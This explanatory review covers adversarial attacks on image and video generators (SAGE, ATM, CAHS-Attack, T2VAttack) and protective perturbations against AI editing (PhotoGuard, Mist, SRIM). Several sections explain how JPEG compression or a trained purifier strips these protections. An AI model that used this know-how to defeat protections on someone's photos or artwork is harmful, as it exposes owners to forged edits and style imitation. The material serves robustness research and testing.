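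Adversarial training has roughly the same effect as adding some variance in every direction. If we add 0.25 to both variances, the weights become 0.8 and about 0.4, and the angle shrinks to about 21 degrees. Following the gradient now moves a point more or less from one class towards the other, which in pictures visibly changes the object.

### Do the perturbations affect people?

If perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong label, people might pick up some of it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly well above chance. This shows that people can predict a machine's mistakes, but not that they would make the same mistakes themselves.

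Controlled studies have tested the second possibility. Elsayed and others (2018) showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and found that the perturbations pushed their answers towards the attack's target. The same perturbations had less effect when turned upside down, so lower image quality alone did not explain the result. Veerabadran and others (2023) gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the attack had changed no colour value by more than 2 steps out of 255.

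These effects on people are small, whereas the same kind of change can make a network give the wrong answer almost every time. Still, they suggest that people and networks differ less in what they respond to than the word "imperceptible" implies. Experiments by Gaziv and others suggest that the difference is even smaller for robust networks.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Linearity describes how small changes accumulate, while fragile features and superposition may explain why a network responds to them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the wrong-label experiment, because a network can learn from perturbations that activate overlapping combinations of useful features. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between fragile features and superposition.

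Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the allowed perturbations, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. A test would change only the overlap and keep the data the same. This is possible in small artificial networks, where adversarial examples disappeared once every class had its own direction, but nobody has a reliable way to do it in a real image network.

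*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use useful features from those that exploit the quirks of one network, which it calls "adversarial bugs". One test is to try the examples on separately trained networks, and another is to train a new network on them with the wrong labels. PGD's examples often pass both tests, while Nakkiran's fail both. The success rate on the attacked network doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since it was 99.6% for PGD and 98.6% for Nakkiran's attack.

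## How are failures found in a text-to-image model?

PGD works on a classifier because each image has a correct label, colour values can be changed in small steps, and one backward pass gives the gradient. None of this holds for a text-to-image model. Many different pictures fit the prompt "a photo of a cat", so there is no single correct output. The words in a prompt can't be changed in small steps as colour values can. The denoising network runs many times between the starting noise and the finished picture, so the gradient has to pass back through every run.

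An attacker can't try every change to a prompt. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 2.4 billion ways to add two of them. At one picture per second, testing them all would take 77 years. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a method that uses tailored prompts to find groups of related errors, faces the same obstacles of a vast prompt space and slow image generation. Diffusion models now need fewer denoising steps to generate an image, but still more than one. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) explains that early models took around 1,000 steps, and that later sampling methods skip some of them with some loss of quality.

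Researchers therefore used to write test prompts by hand, and mostly found the same obvious error, an object missing from a picture that should contain several. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with a method called SAGE. Each prompt starts with "A photo of a" and one of 20 common objects, such as a cat, and SAGE looks for inputs that make the object disappear. A classifier can check whether the object is there, which gives the search something to optimise. The main target was Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open generator built on the latent diffusion design of Rombach and colleagues. The paper also tested two other diffusion models, DeepFloyd and GLIDE, and StyleGAN-XL, which instead makes a picture in one pass.

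### Searching embeddings, prompts and latent codes

SAGE uses several classifiers and adds up their answers:

J(p, z) = Σᵢ Pᵢ(G(p, z))

G is the generator, p the prompt, z the latent code of random noise, and Pᵢ the probability that classifier i gives to the object. The sum J is a substitute loss, used in place of a direct check that the picture matches the prompt. The search changes one of the inputs to minimize J.

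The simplest version adds one token after "A photo of a cat" and adjusts its embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Embeddings consist of continuous numbers, so PGD applies:

τ ← τ − r · α · sign(∇_τ J)

Here τ is the embedding, α is the step size, and r is a random number between 0 and 1 that keeps the search from getting stuck. Every denoising step uses the prompt, so the gradient has a short path from the picture back to the embedding. Liu and colleagues start from zero and limit each value to between −2.5 and 2.5. They take at most 250 steps of 0.001, so every value in the embeddings they found must be within 0.25 of zero.

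An embedding found this way usually does not correspond to a real word. To get a readable prompt, SAGE uses LLaMA, a language model, to list at least 100 words that could come next. PGD then searches for an embedding that removes the cat, with an extra term in the loss that pulls the embedding towards the nearest of these words. When the search stops, SAGE adds the closest word to the prompt and repeats the process, for up to ten words. It optimises two embeddings at once, one for the next word and one for the word after it, because a word that is harmless by itself can make the following word more damaging. For example, adding "fish" to "a photo of a cat" does much more damage when "fighting" comes before it.

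The latent code is also a list of continuous numbers, but it enters only at the start of the denoising process, so the gradient has to pass through every step. If each step shrank the gradient by 30%, a gradient of 1 would fall to 0.0008 after 20 steps and to about 0.00000002 after 50, a value that 16-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Liu and colleagues had to use 16-bit arithmetic when they ran plain PGD on the latent code, because the computation would not otherwise fit on a graphics card with 80 GB of memory.

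SAGE therefore adds a shortcut. If d is the change to the starting code and zₜ is the partly denoised code 20 steps before the end, the search replaces zₜ with

0.9 · zₜ + 0.1 · d

The gradient can then reach d through 20 steps instead of all of them. This gradient is approximate because it uses the effect of a change made late in the process to estimate the effect of a change made at the start. The approximation only guides the search, as in Athalye and colleagues' attack on the rounding filter. SAGE removes the shortcut before it generates the final picture. In a check on 256,000 pairs of pictures, the shortcut changed the classifier's top label in only 0.02% of pairs.

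### When the search fools the classifier

Seven students rated the results, three for each picture, on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted a picture as a failure if its average was below 3. For about three quarters of the pictures, the three ratings were identical or only one of them differed, by a single point. The table compares these verdicts with those of the classifiers for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

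| What the search changed | Method | Success according to classifiers | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | Plain PGD | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Latent code | SAGE | 100.0% | 80.7% |
| Added embedding | Random sampling | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Added embedding | SAGE | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Prompt | Word with the lowest classifier score | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Prompt | SAGE | 55.3% | 59.8% |

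The rows use different standards for success. A latent code yields one picture and is judged on that picture alone. An embedding succeeds if more than 80% of 100 pictures with random starting noise fail, but a prompt needs only 10%. On average, people judged 67.5% of the pictures from successful prompts to be failures, well above the 10% minimum.

Plain PGD on the latent code seemed to succeed in almost two thirds of the runs, but people confirmed only about a fifth of those successes. In the rest, the object was still there and the classifiers had missed it. The gradient passes through the classifiers before it reaches the generator, so the search can lower J by making the generator draw a cat that the classifiers fail to recognise. The result is then an ordinary adversarial example against the classifiers, made by the generator.

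Several classifiers are harder to fool than one, because the same picture has to fool all of them. Liu and colleagues combined a vision transformer, an object detector and a classifier known to be robust to image corruption, but the search still exploited texture and unusual styles. They then trained another classifier on edge maps, which keep little of a picture except its outlines. In 40 runs with the edge-based classifier, people confirmed 77.5% of the failures, compared with 32.5% in runs without it. Changing the classifiers therefore affected the results about as much as changing the attack method would.

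On prompts, the classifiers made the opposite mistake and missed real failures. Given "A photo of a cat drawing a flower", Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower. Because the classifiers found the cat, they reported a failure in only 6% of the pictures, while people reported one in 95%. A classifier that only looks for an object can't detect whether the picture shows the action, number or viewpoint given in the prompt.

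Later work has the same difficulty. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusts the starting noise to make a generator's pictures for one prompt more varied. Sometimes the search blurs one of the pictures, because its measure of difference counts the missing detail as variety. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can check more of a prompt than a classifier can. *FineGRAIN* (2025) uses them as judges for 27 kinds of failure, with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each, and has a person label every picture to check their answers. The human labels are still needed because automated search finds mistakes in vision-language models too. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a question-writing model trained by trial and error found 126 failures in them, while the best simpler method found 109.

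### What SAGE found

Many of the failed prompts are easy for a person to understand. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually gave good pictures for "A photo of a cat and fish", but 97% of its pictures for "A photo of a cat fighting fish" had no cat. The cat was also missing from 96% of the pictures for "A photo of a cat tracking bears". The choice of verb affected the failure rate, which was 66% for "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" and 29% for "A photo of a cat playing with dogs".

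In the fish example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the kind of fish called a "fighting fish". Liu and colleagues did not see this error in version 1.5, GLIDE or DeepFloyd. The picture is still wrong because the cat is missing, but the 97% reflects an ambiguous phrase in one version of one model. It isn't evidence that generators in general can't draw fights.

Other prompts led the model to merge objects, as in a bottle of wine with a cat's head. A striking word near the end of a prompt could dominate the whole picture. A request for cat feet produced fluffy human feet. Asking for a view from below sometimes produced even more front-facing faces.

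Liu and colleagues searched the latent code while keeping the prompt fixed, and found two kinds of failure. Some codes produced distorted pictures with no recognisable object, and caused similar distortions with other prompts. Others produced natural-looking pictures of a suitable background without the requested object. When they aimed the search at a chosen class, they also found distorted pictures that classifiers confidently labelled as that class, such as a white texture with black spots for "Dalmatian".

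These failures matter only if random noise could produce such codes. Liu and colleagues tested whether the values in each code had the mean, variance and bell-shaped distribution of random noise. By this test, 75.0% of the codes found by plain PGD were improbable, compared with 12.7% of SAGE's. Only about 3% of plain PGD's searches therefore produced both a plausible code and a confirmed failure.

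The test ignores how the values are arranged. If someone sorted the values of a random code from lowest to highest, the code would still pass, although no random draw would look like that. Liu and colleagues also showed that the bad codes form connected regions with a non-zero probability, but a non-zero probability is weak evidence in a space with so many dimensions. A code with 64 by 64 positions and four numbers at each has 16,384 values. If a region included 90% of the probability for each value separately, a random draw would fall inside it with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁵⁰.

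Random sampling gives better evidence of whether ordinary users would run into the failures SAGE finds. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, picked five common objects for which it found failures quickly, including umbrellas and basketballs, and generated 25,000 pictures from unaltered random noise. The object was missing from 50.5% of GLIDE's pictures, 9.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's and 2.7% of version 2.1's. SAGE's success rates at finding missing objects, as measured by the classifiers, followed the same order, at 96.5%, 41.5% and 32.0%. At least for these objects, SAGE had found a weakness that ordinary users would also run into, but three models are too few to establish how closely the two rates are related.

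The added embeddings were the most effective. One of them made "A photo of a cat" produce a car every time, while appending the word "car" often gives both a car and a cat. CLIP still rated the altered prompt as closer to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). Some embeddings worked with many different prompts. They show how strongly one vector can affect the model's output, but a user could not carry out this attack by typing a prompt, because the embeddings match no word.

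### Faults in the text encoder and faults in the generator

A wrong picture can mean that the text encoder misunderstood the prompt or that the denoising network couldn't draw what the encoder understood. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP text encoder, with DeepFloyd, which uses a large language model called T5-XXL. These are the shares of pictures that people judged to be failures:

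| Difficulty in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun a verb belongs to | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Which noun an adjective belongs to | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Subject and object of an action | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| A striking word that takes over | 73.3% | 38.6% |
| Specific actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |

DeepFloyd's advantage is greatest when the meaning of the prompt depends on grammar. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, which usually requires only recognising the objects, so its training does little to teach it which object does what. T5, DeepFloyd's text encoder, was trained on text, where word order matters more.

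The advantage is smallest for actions. Stable Diffusion typically drew a good picture but left out the main object. About a third of DeepFloyd's pictures contained every object, but the objects looked strange or distorted, which suggests that the encoder had captured the prompt's meaning and the denoising network couldn't draw the scene. Prompts with fractions gave a similar result. When the prompt was for half of a cat, DeepFloyd often drew a half-covered face or a face without a body. Both models also had trouble drawing parts of objects and unusual viewpoints.

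DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion differ in more than their encoders, so the table can't isolate the encoder's effect. It may also exaggerate DeepFloyd's lead if the prompts were found by searching for failures in Stable Diffusion. When SAGE searched for prompts on DeepFloyd directly, people confirmed that the search had succeeded in 52.1% of runs, compared with 59.8% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. That gap of about eight points is far smaller than the gaps of around 60 points at the top of the table. DeepFloyd, with its larger language model, avoided many known failures, but a new search found others almost as easily.

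### Attacks through the text encoder alone

Running the whole generator for every step of a search is slow. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, avoided it by attacking only CLIP's text encoder. They append five characters to a prompt x to get x′ and choose the characters to minimise

cos(T(x), T(x′))

where T is the text encoder and cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The attack needs no picture at all until the end. If the encoder's output has moved far enough, the generator should draw something else.

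The attack was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The CLIP score, which measures how closely a picture matches the original prompt, was 0.277 without an attack and 0.271 with five random characters. Characters chosen by PGD lowered it to 0.226, and characters chosen by a genetic algorithm, which mutates the candidates and keeps the best, lowered it to 0.203. A gradient-free search beating PGD is less suspicious here than it would be for pixels, because PGD has to treat a choice between whole characters as if it were continuous.

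In one example, adding five characters beginning with "E" to the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced a picture of a robot. The resemblance of "wall" and "E" to the film title *WALL-E* apparently contributed, but it does not account for most of the attack's success. The full string lowered the score from 0.293 to 0.217, while adding only "E" or "WALLE" left it between 0.285 and 0.297.

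*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measures robustness by the change in CLIP score relative to the original score:

1 − |score before − score after| / score before

By this formula, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 73% robust to the genetic algorithm and 98% robust to random characters. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a change that improves the match lowers the score as much as an equal change that harms it.

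Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, changed whole words and used the finished picture to guide the search. Their attack, ATM, gives every word in the vocabulary a score ωᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

weightᵢ = exp((ωᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((ωⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

The gᵢ are random numbers that make the search try different words, and T is a temperature. The generator receives the weighted average of all the word embeddings, so the gradient can adjust the scores smoothly. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and every gᵢ is 0. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.1, the first word has a weight of more than 0.9999, so the average is practically a single word that someone could type.

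ATM keeps the noun that names the object and penalises changes that make the prompt less fluent or alter its meaning. A CLIP-based classifier determines whether the attack has worked. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ATM succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts of the form "A photo of [class]" and 81.2% of long ones. Random word changes succeeded for 79.2% of short prompts and 41.4% of long ones, so random changes alone can achieve most of ATM's success rate on short prompts. The gap is larger on long prompts, but there the random changes also altered the text less, keeping a similarity of 0.94 to the original, compared with 0.84 for ATM. ATM's success on long prompts also fell to 67.2% when the search ran for 150 steps instead of 100. A longer search should not do worse, so these figures depend as much on the attack's settings as on the generator.

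Du and colleagues describe four patterns in the failures. Some objects take shape earlier in the denoising process, and the one that forms first can leave no room for the second. Objects with similar outlines can merge. A prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather in the shape of a salmon, and the researchers got nearly the same picture by starting with a prompt for the salmon alone and switching to the feather after a few steps. Word order also matters. Finally, an added word can change the meaning of a noun, as when "a photo of a bat" becomes "a photo of a bat and a ball" and the generator draws a baseball bat.

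Requiring a high similarity score between two texts preserves the correct answer much less reliably than a small limit on pixel changes does. Adding a single word can change what the prompt asks for, so that a different picture is the right answer. Human checks of the pictures don't solve this unless people also judge what the altered prompt means. In SAGE's tests, raters also checked whether the prompts were intelligible, which lowered the success rate from 58.6% to 56.3% when LLaMA supplied the words and from 60.5% to 48.0% when GPT-2 did.

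Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, try to make the model produce a chosen object or style rather than just any failure. They first generate pictures of the target, then search for words that CLIP's text encoder places close to those pictures. At each step, the gradient updates continuous vectors, and the encoder processes the real words nearest to them. They also remove words related to the target from the vocabulary so that a simple keyword filter would not detect the attack. In their example, replacing one word or adding two changed the picture to a rooster.

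*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also targets the text encoder, but with a more thorough search. A genetic algorithm first changes three characters anywhere in the prompt. A tree search then adds three more at the end, trying many continuations and keeping the one that moves CLIP's output furthest. The CLIP score fell from 0.279 to 0.149 on short prompts and from 0.318 to 0.253 on long ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's fragility comes largely from its text encoder, but they still tested version 1.4. Their limit on changes also doesn't protect the name of the object, so three changed characters can erase a short word like "hen" completely, though they leave "bicycle" readable.

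Their comparison also shows how much reported success depends on the measure. ATM lowered the CLIP score on short prompts only from 0.279 to 0.269, although it succeeded for 91.1% of the classes by its own measure. A success rate counts every change of the top label, even between two similar animals, while the CLIP score measures how well the pictures match the text on average. On long prompts, Zhuang and colleagues' genetic attack left the CLIP score unchanged at 0.318.

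### Newer generators

The attacks of 2023 and 2024 mostly target generators with a single CLIP text encoder, so their results can't be assumed to hold for newer systems. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP encoders, Stable Diffusion 3 has three encoders, FLUX has two and HiDream-I1 has four, and that the newer systems include large language models such as T5-XXL or Llama. The denoising network has also changed. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 dev as transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

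*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) comes closer to isolating the text encoder than the comparison with DeepFloyd did. Its attack changes up to a set number of characters in a caption to shift the outputs of both text encoders in Stable Diffusion XL. The experiment then replaces those encoders with versions trained to resist such changes and leaves the rest of the generator as it was. With the robust encoders, pictures made from attacked captions matched the original captions clearly better, even when only one character had changed. A different CLIP model measured the match, which makes it less likely that the attack had only fooled the model used for scoring. For small spelling changes, then, a good part of the fault lies in the text encoder, and training can reduce it.

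Even with a better encoder, the picture still depends on the starting noise. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows visibly good and bad pictures generated from the same prompt with different starting noise, on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3. It cites evidence that a substantial part of the errors in number, position and attributes depends on this noise. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some samples of starting noise give pictures that fit the prompt even when the prompt has little influence on denoising, while others give pictures that drift away from the prompt under strong guidance.

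One proposed cause is that training on rare subjects covers only a small part of the space of noise. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes this explanation to Samuel and others (2023), and adds that most starting noise then produces poor pictures of those subjects. This would also explain why SAGE found missing objects more easily for some classes than for others. When a prompt is tested with a single picture, the result may therefore be due to the starting noise rather than the prompt.

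### One word can stop a video

Video generators also produce motion, which an attack can damage. In *T2VAttack*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) tested four of these generators: ModelScope, which uses a CLIP text encoder; CogVideoX and Open-Sora, which use T5; and HunyuanVideo, which uses a version of Llama. They measured how well each video matched the original prompt using a model that compares videos and text. They measured motion using optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture shifts from one frame to the next.

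Their attacks use no gradients. The insertion attack puts a random word in front of the prompt, generates a video, and keeps the most damaging of 64 such words. The substitution attack removes each word in turn to see which ones matter, then replaces the important ones with synonyms. For comparison, Li and colleagues adapted the attack of Zhuang and colleagues to each model's own text encoder. The table gives the scores before and after each attack. For each model, it shows the more damaging of the two word attacks:

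| Generator | Match with prompt: before | Encoder attack | Word attack | Motion: before | Encoder attack | Word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 77.0 | 52.7 | 83.6 | 76.9 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 82.2 | 58.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 36.6 |

The word attacks worked on all four models, including those with large language encoders. Inserting one word removed more than 90% of the measured motion on ModelScope and Open-Sora. HunyuanVideo lost the least motion, but its match with the prompt fell about as much as ModelScope's. HunyuanVideo rewrites prompts before using them, and Li and colleagues credit this step with neutralising much of the insertion attack.

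The encoder attack barely worked, although it changed the encoders' output a lot. The size of that change had almost no correlation with how much worse the video matched the prompt. This weakens the claim that a generator's fragility comes mainly from its text encoder. Larger encoders can't fully explain the attack's failure, because it also failed on ModelScope, which is built on Stable Diffusion and still uses CLIP. Prompt length may play a part, as it did for the same attack on long image prompts. A tester who called any of these four video models robust because an encoder attack did little damage would be wrong.

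The word attacks also have weaknesses. On ModelScope, the drop in match grew steadily with the number of words tried, from 11.9 points with eight to 25.1 with 64. Choosing the worst of more and more varied videos would increase the drop even if the inserted words had no special effect, so a fair comparison would be with the worst of 64 videos made from the unaltered prompt with different starting noise. The synonyms are also doubtful. Replacing the most important word with a synonym lowered the match by 21.6 points, almost as much as deleting it, which lowered the match by 21.8. Some of these synonyms may fit a different sense of the word, in which case the prompt's meaning changed and the video should have changed too.

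Li and colleagues see a practical risk when prompts pass through other people's software, such as an autocomplete plugin that could insert a damaging word. A user who types the prompt directly has no reason to sabotage the result, so for most generators these searches serve as tests.

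## Can a perturbation stop AI from editing a photograph?

Anyone can download a photograph posted online, upload it to an AI editor and describe a change, and the result may show someone doing a thing they never did. An owner who wants to prevent this can add a perturbation before posting, which might make the editor fail the way a classifier does. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) call this immunizing the photograph in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. Aleksander Mądry co-wrote both this paper and the PGD paper. The new method, PhotoGuard, uses PGD with the roles reversed, so the photo's owner runs the attack and the opponent is whoever wants to edit the photo without permission.

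Salman and colleagues want to make forging a photo with AI harder than typing a sentence. They don't claim to prevent all forgeries, since people can still make them by hand in Photoshop.

### Two ways to attack an editor

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the editor they attacked, takes a photo, a prompt and a mask that marks the part to change. Like other latent diffusion models, it first compresses the photo into a latent code. PhotoGuard's simpler attack targets only the encoder E that does this:

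minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(grey)‖₂²  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where "grey" is a plain grey picture. If the attack succeeds, a person still sees the original photo, but the denoising network receives a code close to that of a grey picture and has little to base its edit on. Salman and colleagues used 200 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 16/255.

The editor still follows the prompt, however. Given an immunized photo of two men watching tennis and a prompt about a wedding, Stable Diffusion still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible faults. The other attack therefore targets the finished picture:

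minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖₂²  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the whole editor, including its response to the prompt, and x_target is a picture the owner chooses, such as a grey image or random noise. In the same example, this attack made the wedding suits disappear.

Attacking the whole editor takes a lot of memory because the editor runs the denoising network many times, and backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every run. If one step took 2 gigabytes, 100 steps would take 200, and the largest graphics card that Salman and colleagues used had 40. They solved this by computing the gradient through only a few of the steps. The result is approximate, but as with SAGE's shortcut, it only guides the search. The owner still has to run the editor with some prompt, without knowing which one the opponent will use.

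### The test with 60 edits

Salman and colleagues made 60 edits of various photos, with and without immunization, and measured how far apart the results were. Their main measure was FID, a distance between two sets of images that compares the features a classifier network finds in them. PSNR compares each pair of edits pixel by pixel, in decibels, and is higher for more similar pictures:

| Perturbation | FID | PSNR |
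|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 82.6 | 19.2 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 14.9 |
| Attack on the whole editor | 167.6 | 13.6 |

The drop in PSNR from 19.2 to 13.6 means the average squared difference between the pictures is about 3.7 times as large. The FID values should be compared with the first row, because random noise already gives 82.6 even though Salman and colleagues describe those edits as almost identical to the normal ones. FID is also unreliable for sets as small as 60, but the three perturbations rank in the same order on their other measures.

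These measures show how much the edit changed, so a different but convincing wedding photo would count as a success for PhotoGuard. The evidence that the edits became unconvincing is a set of example pictures and a drop in CLIP's score for how well the edits matched their prompts. Salman and colleagues also searched for starting noise that gave a realistic edit of the original photo, then used the same noise for the immunized one. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real opponent would keep trying new starting noise until an edit looked right. PhotoGuard is meant to make editing harder, but this test doesn't measure how many more tries an immunized photo takes.

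### Protecting an artist's style

Artists have a related problem, because people can adapt an image generator to imitate their style using only a few of their works. Glaze and Mist, both from 2023, add perturbations to artworks to disrupt this adaptation. Mist moves an artwork's latent code towards that of a fixed pattern, much as PhotoGuard moves a photo's latent code towards that of a grey image.

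*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig and others, 2024) tested such protections. Two of its authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier broken many defences for classifiers. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple processing, such as adding random noise or enlarging the picture, was enough to weaken both Glaze and Mist.

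Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Mist, PhotoGuard and two protections that attack the denoising network, AdvDM and SDS. They taught Stable Diffusion 1.5 the styles of three artists from seven protected works each, with a budget of 8/255, and generated 100 pictures per artist. CLIP then judged the style of each picture. The table gives the share that CLIP assigned to the right style. EditorClean is a purifier that Zhao and colleagues built:

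| Protection | No processing | Saved as JPEG | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 0.7% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| PhotoGuard | 12.3% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| AdvDM | 9.0% | 66.0% | 99.7% |
| SDS | 16.7% | 64.7% | 99.7% |

With unprotected works, the share was 99.7%. All four protections were very effective until someone processed the pictures, but JPEG compression alone undid most of the effect of Mist and PhotoGuard. Websites often compress uploaded pictures, so an artist could lose the protection without anyone trying to remove it. The CLIP-based share is a coarse measure, though. By FID, imitations from models trained on compressed works were still clearly worse than those from models trained on unprotected works, except after EditorClean.

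### A published photograph can't be updated

An owner who perturbs a photograph to stop AI from editing it is attacking the editing model. With classifiers, the defender was at a disadvantage, but here the attacker is. The owner must choose a perturbation before posting the photograph, while the opponent can use any editor or removal method available at the time of the edit. If a better removal method appears five years later, the owner can protect new photos against it, but not the copies that people have already saved.

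Salman and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed that the companies developing editors offer immunization themselves. When training a new model, a company could add a backdoor that makes the model fail on the old perturbations, so that older photos stay protected. This could work for companies that cooperate or that governments compel to take part, but the opponent could switch to an editor from a developer that doesn't.

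Zhao and colleagues point out another disadvantage for the owner. If a perturbation fails on a different image generator, an opponent can use that generator to rebuild the photo without the perturbation. The opponent can then edit the clean copy with any model, including the one for which the owner computed the perturbation. In contrast, an adversarial example that doesn't transfer to another classifier fails only on that classifier.

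EditorClean is a version of FLUX.1 Fill, an open image model with 12 billion weights, that Zhao and colleagues trained to reproduce a picture without its noise. They used about 2,000 ordinary pictures with random noise added for training, and no protected pictures. Training took about four hours on a single graphics card, and purifying a photo takes about a minute.

EditorClean was tested on 2,100 editing tasks against six protections, all computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without purification, the PSNR between edits of the protected photo and edits of the original was between 13.8 and 16.0. After EditorClean, it was between 17.5 and 19.4. Purifying an unprotected photo gives 19.6, because EditorClean itself changes the picture slightly, so some protections had almost no effect left. PhotoGuard retained the most, at 17.5. These figures are for a budget of 16/255, which already visibly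 distorted the protected photos. With a budget of 8/255, the PSNR after purification was between 19.4 and 19.7 for all six, so the protection had disappeared.

In this test, the owners did not plan for the purifier. An owner could follow the gradient through it, as Athalye and colleagues did with the filters of classifier defences. Zhao and colleagues made the same omission when they tested EditorClean on an ImageNet classifier. They ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, without differentiating through the purifier. With a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and putting EditorClean in front of the classifier restored it to 65.6%. The 65.6% doesn't measure how the system would do against an attacker who knew about the purifier. The omission is less serious for photographs, because the owner doesn't know which purifier an opponent will use.

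### Shrinking the photo

An opponent may weaken the perturbation without trying to remove it. Phones take photos of 10 megapixels or more, and editors shrink their input to between about 0.25 and 4 megapixels. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied how this shrinking affects a perturbation.

Shrinking a photo can weaken the perturbation. Suppose the perturbation raises or lowers each colour value by 4 steps, independently of neighbouring pixels. If the editor shrinks the photo to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel is the average of 16 old ones. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical change falls from 4 steps to 1. The owner can instead compute the perturbation on a shrunken copy and enlarge it, but it then works best at one size, which may not be the size the editor uses. Averaging the gradient over random sizes, as in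 Expectation over Transformation, helps more but is less effective at the largest and smallest sizes.

The method of Guo and colleagues, SRIM, covers the range with a few fixed sizes, six for a photo of 12 megapixels. It keeps a running estimate rₖ of how far the perturbation moves the encoder's output at each size k, and chooses the size for the next PGD step with a probability proportional to

exp(−rₖ / 0.1)

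If the estimate is 1.4 for one size and 1.5 for another, SRIM picks the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. It therefore works mostly on the sizes where the protection is weakest.

Guo and colleagues tested 160 photos with a budget of 4/255. They measured the difference between edits with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical ones. The table gives the results on FLUX.2-klein 4B, an open editor, at whichever size the protection worked least well:

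| Protection | Smallest difference between edits |
|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, computed at 1 megapixel | 0.077 |
| Mist, computed at 1 megapixel | 0.097 |
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.192 |
| SRIM's objective, averaged over sizes | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 |

More than half of SRIM's improvement over Mist comes from its objective. PhotoGuard and Mist pull the latent code towards a fixed target, while SRIM pushes it as far as possible from the original in any direction. One drawback is a more visible perturbation, but SRIM also did better when Guo and colleagues compared the methods at equal visibility.

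Resizing by the editor is therefore a much smaller problem now, but compression remains a problem. In a test on 40 photos, saving them as JPEGs of quality 75 lowered SRIM's worst result from 0.398 to 0.150. Adding random noise of 8 steps before compression lowered it to 0.077, hardly better than the 0.070 that Mist achieved with averaging over sizes. SRIM also requires access to the editor's encoder. One perturbation worked on all three FLUX.2 editors in the study because they share an encoder, but the fourth editor, InstructPix2Pix, uses a different one.

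### Models that both read and edit images

Systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can answer questions about a picture as well as edit it, and outsiders don't know how they process it. Zhao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and three other recent editors on photos protected against editing by Stable Diffusion 1.5. All five made the requested changes, with quality comparable to edits of clean photos. The paper illustrates this with only a few pictures, but Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result from a larger test in *MIRAGE*.

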